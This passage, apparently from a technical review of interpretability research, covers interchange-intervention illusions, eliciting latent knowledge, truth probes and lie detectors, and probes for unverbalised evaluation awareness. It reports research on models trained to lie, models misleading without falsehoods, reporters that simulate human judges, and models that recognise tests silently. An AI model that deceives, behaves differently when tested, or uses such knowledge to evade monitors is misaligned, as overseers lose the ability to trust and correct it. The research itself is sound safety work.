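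The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. For every amount from 1 to 9, the maps produced the intended answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time, even though a carry never changes a sum by any of these amounts. Success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable there.

They also moved test prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other diagonal, so moving a sum to the region where the other class normally lies did not change its answer. Copying one coordinate therefore changes the answer, but copying both does not. The same is true of the gender example, where copying both g and n leaves n at −1. By contrast, when the rule was genuine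 (a plural subject takes a plural verb), each class lay inside the region that produces its own verb form.

Removing the plane from Llama's activations reduced its accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model's accuracy barely depends on the plane, although later layers can sometimes compensate for missing information. These results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the network, or one stored non-linearly.

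Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal that a map joins unrelated directions. In another experiment, a map made the topic of a review (entertainment or food) control whether Llama called it positive or negative. Swapping the mapped activations between reviews on different topics made the intended word about 37 times more likely relative to the other, even with nouns and adjectives absent from training. But swaps between two reviews on the same topic also shifted the answer, so this map imitated a real variable less well.

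### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The idea that a successful swap can mislead in this way is older. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only the third unit transmits the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning that it is always zero. Suppose the investigator copies the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit didn't change. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

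They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it had to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name came first, once in the hidden units of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, and once in the common channel through which the layers communicate. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each edit removed. At 100, the average preference disappears, and above 100 it reverses.

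| What the edit copies | MLP | Common channel |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Most of the MLP direction's effect comes from a component that doesn't reach the rest of the network. Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthens the preference for the correct name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The effect of the direction in the common channel doesn't depend on such a component. They also traced which parts of the network write to that direction, and they consider it faithful.

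Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as facts about the geometry of activations. Earlier layers make activations vary in many directions, and later layers generally ignore some of that variation, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. For example, both sides accept the direction of the toy network's third unit as faithful, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the remainder had only 20 per cent of the original effect.

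That figure depends on how they scaled the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They patched with it at its existing length, which is less than one. Patches along a single direction normally use length one, and at that length it keeps the whole effect. So does the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network has only one output and removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction whichever one you start with. The test therefore can't distinguish good from bad directions in this network. This supports the objection to the toy example but is little evidence about an MLP with 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the toy distinction artificial, because rotating the hidden units gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one.

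Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that several components usually contribute to such a choice, so a component matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference. The two sides largely agree that this MLP doesn't carry the variable, but disagree about whether its score would mislead a careful investigator. The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues.

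Parasite features are harder to dismiss as mere geometry. Here the discriminative direction can affect some later computations. For example, a model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but ignore it when choosing a verb. The steering direction can also be active on ordinary inputs, since sentences with plural subjects move activations along it. An edit can therefore produce an activation that looks normal for some other input. Most importantly, the false rule joins two separate concepts. No one thinks a competent model of English makes verbs agree with gender, so this case has a known wrong answer, while the dispute over GPT-2 did not.

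### Comparing a part with the whole

Copying the whole activation is a useful check because it involves no learning and can transfer only what the source run produced. In the example with g at −3 and +3, a full copy leaves n at −1, whereas swapping (g + n)/√2 alone raises n by 3. Swapping the other rotated coordinate, (g − n)/√2, lowers n by 3, so the two effects cancel when both coordinates are swapped.

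In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, in general, if an investigator splits a small change in an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole change. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

They used distributed alignment search, which restricts the map to a rotation, to train single directions on 78 tasks in six small language models. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations, each a region of the sentence at one layer, copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. In one film review, copying the whole activation at a verb moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer by 9 per cent of the effect of switching the entire input, while copying the learned direction moved it by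 86 per cent. At 4,300 locations, copying the direction had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and their median was 4 per cent of the effect of switching the input.

The training objective causes much of the excess, because the usual loss keeps falling as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained with the usual loss typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of switching the input, depending on the model. When the same random starting directions were instead trained to match that effect, the median difference was 3 per cent. The excess remained on held-out data.

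An excess isn't enough to identify a parasite feature. The direction in GPT-2's common channel scored 140.7 per cent and the whole activation 123.6, but Makelov and colleagues had other good evidence for the direction. It probably captures the name-order variable, with some extra effect from training. A direction without an excess can still be illusory, since the illusory direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The strongest warning sign is a learned direction that has a large effect at a location where copying the whole activation has none. Two real variables could still be cancelling each other out there, but then neither would improve the network's overall performance.

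### Blocks that keep their meaning

A researcher who already knows which coordinates hold which variable can rule out some maps in advance. Zaghw and colleagues' rule allows a map to change coordinates within a block but not to mix blocks, so it excludes both maps in the gender example if g and n are separate blocks. In the original coordinates, making the subject feminine means setting g to 1 and leaving n alone. In the coordinates g and n − 1.5g, the same change also requires lowering the second coordinate by 1.5 times the change in g. Setting only the first coordinate would change number as well as gender.

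Mixing blocks can be harmless. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and each high-level variable records whether the two bits in its block differ. A map that flips both bits of the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but the first variable doesn't change because its two bits always flip together.

Zaghw and colleagues guarantee the meaning of an edit only if the blocks match the high-level variables exactly and the edit sets a complete block. Setting only part of a block has no such guarantee, because the variable may depend on every coordinate in the block. Several settings of a complete block can stand for the same category, so the investigator also needs a rule for choosing one. In their experiment, Zaghw and colleagues chose the setting closest to the current activation.

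That experiment used small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data with two known variables. The researchers edited a block in one network and transferred the edit to networks trained separately. Four of ten such networks reconstructed the data well enough to include. In those four, the squared error after an edit was at most 1.2 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with about 0.8 per cent for reconstruction alone. This is encouraging, but the networks' structure matched the data's, and the researchers used labelled examples to identify the blocks. For Llama's supposed carry variable, no one knows which coordinates belong together, so we can't use the rule to tell whether a map has mixed them.

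### A room probe that turns the agent around

The same mistake is possible with the probe for the agent's room. Suppose the probe reads only a trace of wall colour, yellow for the kitchen and green for the office, that the network never uses. Editing along the probe's direction then has no effect on the agent, which correctly counts against the probe.

But the probe's direction may also overlap slightly with the direction that controls the agent's move. A strong enough edit along the probe's direction will then turn the agent around, because the strength α can magnify a small overlap just as the factor of 1.5 magnified the difference in gender. The usual control, a random direction of the same length, could miss this problem because it may overlap less. The risk is greater with a learned swap, because training directly rewards this overlap.

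One check is to copy the whole activation from an office run into a kitchen run at the same layer and token. If the agent still heads anticlockwise, but copying only the learned coordinate sends it clockwise, the coordinate is probably adding a connection that the network doesn't make. Another check is to repaint the kitchen green. If the coordinate switches to its office value while the unedited agent still moves correctly from the kitchen, the coordinate is tracking the paint color.

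The investigator can also adapt the arithmetic control. Both the hall and the office require a clockwise move, so the same kind of map could be trained to make the hall produce a clockwise move and the office an anticlockwise one. The network's task doesn't require that rule. If the map succeeds anyway, its success with the correct rule is weak evidence about how the network works.

A more demanding check changes the goal from the store to the hall. This reverses the correct moves, to clockwise from the kitchen and anticlockwise from the office. Swapping "office" into a kitchen run should now turn the agent anticlockwise, but if the coordinate is joined directly to the move, the swap will still push the agent clockwise. This check requires an agent that can pursue either goal and a layer where the network has not yet combined the room with the goal.

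## Which statements a language model believes

Fitting a truth probe requires statements labeled "true" or "false". Like the labels for the agent's room, these labels describe the world rather than the model's beliefs. But no simulator records which statements are true, so people have to supply the labels. If people are mistaken about something the model knows, their labels will be wrong about both the world and the model's beliefs.

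### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an automated vault that guards a diamond. An AI system, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner picks one whose predicted footage looks good. But a plan can also produce good footage by tampering with the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, it must have registered the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

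The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter is therefore a bridge function whose categories are answers. It learns from labels that people give to scenarios simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

At least two reporters would fit the labels perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. A human simulator instead takes the predicted footage and predicts what a person watching it would conclude.

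| What a thief does | Diamond in the vault? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no |
| Steals it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | no | no | no | no |
| Steals it and feeds the camera a flawless false image | no | yes | no | yes |

The reporters give different answers only for the flawless image, which fools people. If the training data leaves that case out, both reporters get the same loss. Including it is worse, because a person would label it "yes" and training would then penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. The owner could stage such a theft and label it correctly, but could do this only for tricks that people can think of.

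Another idea is to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator needs only the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would consider consistent with the footage, so its answers vary with the state without describing it.

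*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this problem. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

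The result for perfect feedback depends heavily on the assumption that the training method doesn't favour any optimally performing system over another. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on answers alone, but it doesn't establish how often a simulator would appear, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine activations.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. Otherwise, the developers could ask about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be. A direct translator can exist only if there is a faithful bridge function.

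### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second removes most of the effect of the final word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

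L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, but 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both are 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which side is "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

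On average over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent. The method seemed to detect correct answers that were represented inside the model even when its output was wrong.

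That interpretation is now mostly of historical interest. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, can give a loss of zero. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero.

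The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a search will find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran the method on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes perfectly identified which word had been added.

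Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a direction that recorded only "Banana" would give p⁺ = p⁻, and the loss above could never fall below 0.2. To do better, the probe needs a direction that separates texts combining "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative" from texts with the opposite combinations. Like colour in Othello, this is a product of two simpler features, and a linear probe can read it only if the network has already computed it. The activations evidently contain many such products, so consistency under negation does little to distinguish truth from other features.

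In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The method predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, almost half of the probes still learned her view on the texts that attitude affected. Probes like these are small-scale human simulators, because they track the opinion of an expert in the prompt.

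### Truth probes, negation and wording

Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the facts were negated, even if the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. The probes may have learned whether a statement links things that usually go together. Such a probe would fail on negation because "Paris is not the capital of France" links Paris with France just as strongly.

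Later probes do better. Garg (2026) re-analyzed the probes that Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted to Llama-2 models and showed how much of their success comes from wording. The baseline is the accuracy of a predictor that sees only short runs of words and letters from each statement. It scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on nine of the eleven datasets, so wording alone is of little help in predicting the answers there. On the other two, which compare numbers, it scored 0.97 and 0.99, so a high probe score on those statements would be almost no evidence about the model.

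Testing a probe on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on is more informative. The two probe columns in the table are for the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
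| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the two tests on translations, the probes get 92 to 98 per cent of the way from the floor to a perfect score. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so these probes must be detecting something more general than wording.

The other two tests show what can go wrong. A predictor that learns from "larger than" statements that the first number should be bigger will get every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the wording predictor did. The probe on the smaller model was wrong 93 per cent of the time, so it had probably learned the order of the numbers rather than whether the statements were true. The successful probes were trained on opposite kinds of statement together, where such a rule doesn't help. Balanced training therefore seems to fix much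 of the negation problem, but the investigator has to know which features of the statements to balance.

A wording floor also can't separate truth from what people generally accept. People generally accept the true translations and city facts and reject the false ones, so labelling the statements by truth or by acceptance gives the same labels.

A truth probe would be most useful for catching a model that says one thing and believes another. *Did you lie* tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they still believed the opposite of what they said. Without that evidence, a detector's failure could mean that training had changed what the model believed. Detection of prompted lies improved as models became more capable, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. Success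 on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a model that had learned to deceive.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because it would correctly label a misleading but true statement "true". Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

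### Four standards and a test for each

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that these failures come from relying on one sign of belief at a time. Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the payment and may not care about it. Investigators do, however, have complete access to the model's activations. Each of the four standards Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like representation suggests a test, but each leaves rival explanations open when used alone.

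| Standard | A test | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decode settled facts that the model should know | "True and easy to check online" |
| Coherence | Compare "A is left of B" with "B is right of A" and "A is not left of B" | What a character in the prompt thinks |
| Uniformity | Fit the probe on cities and use it unchanged on numbers | "Most people accept this" |
| Use | Shift the activation for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and ask what to take out in the rain | A direction that steers the answer without carrying truth |

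Accuracy can only be tested on statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which excludes most questions where a model's opinion would be interesting. Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that thinks it probably is should also think it probably isn't odd. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect the method to handle compound statements, so a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" should also work on the two joined by "and".

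Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model that stored truth in a different place for every subject might still track truth, but nobody could decode its beliefs on a new subject. Better decoding methods could make such a scattered representation usable. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ between plain and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against strict uniformity.

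Use is the hardest criterion to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its goal. A model can use the same accurate belief to inform or to deceive, and its answers will differ. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true and edited the supposed truth direction to see whether the answer got worse. This is useful evidence, but only for cases where the task is to report the truth.

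Applying all four standards together is much more demanding, but the rival property "most people who write about this would agree" could still meet them. It is accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent, and applicable to any subject, and using it would help a model trained to predict human text. This is the human simulator again, and testing on settled facts can't rule it out.

An example that Friedl and colleagues use for a different purpose suggests a way to do so. An investigator could fit a probe for "this program is correct" on programs that engineers judge correctly, then test it on programs with bugs that engineers miss. Running the programs would provide the correct labels. The test should include only bugs that the model repairs when asked to improve the program, since the model has presumably noticed those. The probe is reading something the model has worked out if it flags those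 bugs, and predicting a human verdict if it repeats the engineers' mistakes.

### What would make the attribution correct

A list of tests doesn't define belief, so Chalmers turns to theories of what gives mental states their content. Most of these theories rely on information, use or both. Under the information principle, a state represents that the diamond is gone if it occurs when the diamond is gone, at least under suitable conditions. Under the use principle, it represents this if it leads to behaviour that makes sense if the diamond is gone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often allows several interpretations, so many philosophers now combine the two.

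A system can hold attitudes other than belief toward the same proposition, so a state's content alone doesn't make it a belief. Belief differs from other attitudes in how it combines with goals to guide action. A system that desires an outcome tends to do what it believes will bring that outcome about. For example, a vault system that believes the diamond is gone should start a search if it wants the diamond back, but should stop trying to remove it if it wants the diamond gone.

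Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes "propositional interpretability". Its long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of what a system judges, wants and considers probable. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain move will win.

Probes are still far from identifying everything a language model believes. Each one usually covers a single proposition that the investigator chose beforehand, and fitting it requires knowing when that proposition is true. In small artificial worlds, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for a separate probe for each proposition. Their probes detect names and countries separately and then determine which belong together, which yields statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still handles only the kinds of statement it was built for, and no comparable method exists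 for goals.

Probes also detect what is active at the moment, whereas a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. The counterpart of such a stored belief in a network would lie in its weights, which researchers have tried to edit. Meng and colleagues (2022) changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But as Chalmers notes, the edit seems to work in only one direction, since the model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could complete that sentence.

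### What characters believe

The plot of a story determines what each character believes, and truth probes have nothing comparable. In a classic test, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. The reader knows the chocolate has moved, but Maxi still believes it is in the blue cupboard.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that linear probes could decode both points of view, self and other, from a model's activations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on, so the directions are less likely to be specific to one set of stories.

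In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes, with and without fine-tuning, and found that probes decoded other people's beliefs substantially better from larger models and from fine-tuned ones. But larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more inputs, so its score could rise even if the model represented beliefs no better. The team used control tasks to rule out such explanations and concluded that the representations have real structure. Editing the activations also corrected some of the models' wrong answers about what characters believed.

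Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could impair these same representations. The controls address the worry that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading out what the model represents. They don't show that the representation is coherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, which requires the decoded belief to stay the same when the statement is rephrased.

Other studies trace how a model separates a character's belief from reality. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other knowing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, used simpler texts, in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found that the model stores "blue"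 without a tag marking it as Anna's belief, and selects the right colour when it processes the question. If so, the word "blue" is the wrong place to probe for "Anna believes this".

"Belief" may also be too narrow a label. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that respond when a character's belief differs from reality. The same heads respond when a photograph no longer matches the scene it shows, and even in tasks that use no natural language. They seem to track whether any representation differs from the current state of the world. An investigator who used only stories about people would have called them belief detectors, and the probe's score would not have revealed the mistake. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to belief.

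None of this directly reveals what the model itself believes. The reader's point of view comes closest, but in a story it reflects only what the narrator has established. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods that search without labels will also have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

### A state in the network or a description of behaviour

On one view, a belief is whatever best explains what a system does. Davidson and Dennett defended versions of this view for people. One point in its favour is that people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs for thousands of years without examining brains. Applied to AI, the view avoids arguments about hidden states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a similar approach to deception, which counts a model as deceptive if it persistently gives answers that users predictably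 misunderstand, whatever its internal motives.

The evidence on uniformity and routing also gives this view some support. If a model stores truth differently for different kinds of statement, or assembles a character's belief only when a question requires it, the network may contain no single item that counts as a belief, though the model as a whole could still behave as if it believed things.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for an internal state because behaviour is an especially poor guide to what language models believe. Fine-tuning rewards answers that people like, and a model's output may only continue its prompt. They accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation, but claim that finding one that meets the four standards would help explain a model's success and let researchers read its beliefs on new subjects. If no such representation exists, they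 think it would be much less useful to say that the model has beliefs.

Some critics reject both views because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to form accurate beliefs in many areas because this helped them do so. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the arguments that training on next-word prediction prevents a model from representing the world and that memorisation and shortcuts explain everything it does. These replies show that a language model could have beliefs, but not that any particular model does.

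Chalmers thinks disputes about which systems "really" believe things are partly about what words mean, and he proposes speaking of generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the temperature and has a target for it. He suggests that a model whose answer changes with the phrasing of the question has no stable belief on the matter, much as people are sometimes in between believing something and not believing it.

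The probe results support the view that models have an internal state tracking whether simple factual statements are true, because a direction learned from number comparisons also separates true translations from false ones. The evidence is weaker that models use that state for anything other than judging truth. The behavioural view is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers about geography, since they only need a record of its past answers. The owner of the vault needs to know the internal state, because behaviour might not reveal the tampering until the theft happens.

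## Whether a model suspects it is being tested

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards, but the tests work only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Some models write this suspicion in their reasoning, but how often they do so is a poor guide to how often they notice a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When the institute asked about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised a test 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

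Training a probe to detect suspicion that a model doesn't put in writing would require labels showing when the model is suspicious, and nobody has them. Asking the model changes its input. The source of a prompt doesn't show whether the model is suspicious either, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a bridge function that Anthropic trained without such labels. It outputs sentences rather than a category from a fixed set.

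### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training goes through these steps:

1. Run the original model, with its weights frozen, on a piece of text. Record the activation h at one token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and rescale it to length one.
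2. Give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A language model normally converts each token into a vector before the first layer. At one special token in this prompt, a scaled-up copy of h takes that vector's place.
3. Let the verbaliser write a description z of four or five short snippets, less than 500 tokens in all.
4. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h. A learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
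5. Adjust both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns to predict h from z by ordinary regression. The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement, because it affects the error only through the words it samples. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

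The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² computed over whole activations, so always guessing the average activation would score 0. The versions for Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list the features that a language model would use to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned.

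To measure suspicion, the researchers still needed a category, so they had another language model grade each description for references to a test. The method therefore still uses a label set, but only at the last step, after training. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. This is good evidence that the grader classifies the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

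### What reconstruction leaves open

Imagine that the verbaliser swapped the words "test" and "holiday" wherever they occurred, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every description of a test would now be false, but every reconstructed activation would be the same as before. The same holds for any reversible rewriting σ:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The squared error therefore can't determine what the words mean. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes of style tie them to their ordinary meanings. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description has to identify an activation for the reconstructor, and that a false description can do this.

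One danger is that the descriptions contain a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the descriptions probably rely little on such a code. But the test can't detect a plain sentence with the wrong meaning. If "the model suspects a test" actually stood for "this looks like an exam", the French translation would preserve the mistake.

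The other danger is that the verbaliser invents plausible content, as it certainly does about the input. One description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" when the prompt contained only the start of a rhyme about a carrot. Such inventions were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme of a text rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

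In principle, reconstruction should expose invented claims, because a claim that doesn't reflect the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. Deleting true claims did raise the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check a single claim. The training score applies to the whole description, so a description with false claims can still score well because of its true ones. This is why *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately. All of these findings concern claims that a reader can check against the input, and the error rate for claims about what the model thinks is unknown. The warm start gives some reason for concern, because Claude's lists were guesses about what a model would be thinking, and a verbaliser that learned to make similar guesses would resemble the reporter that predicts human answers.

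More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that made-up details became more common as they trained autoencoders for three families of open models. They limited this increase by scoring each description on the whole range of activations compatible with it instead of on a single activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how useful the descriptions were on several tasks, including dating excerpts from old books and naming the method behind a mental calculation. Scores on those two tasks fell after the first 100 of 500 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving.

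### Indirect checks on suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the model's suspicion, so they changed conditions that ought to raise or lower it and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as suspicious if the grader flagged the description of at least one token.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Readings of suspicion exceeded 5 per cent on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote of any suspicion. Anthropic's own summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives some of the figures: 16 per cent in a test of whether the model destroys files while coding, 26 per cent on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 per cent on conversations from claude.ai.

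The 5 per cent threshold is based on 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two of them, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, so their topic was enough for the method to flag them.

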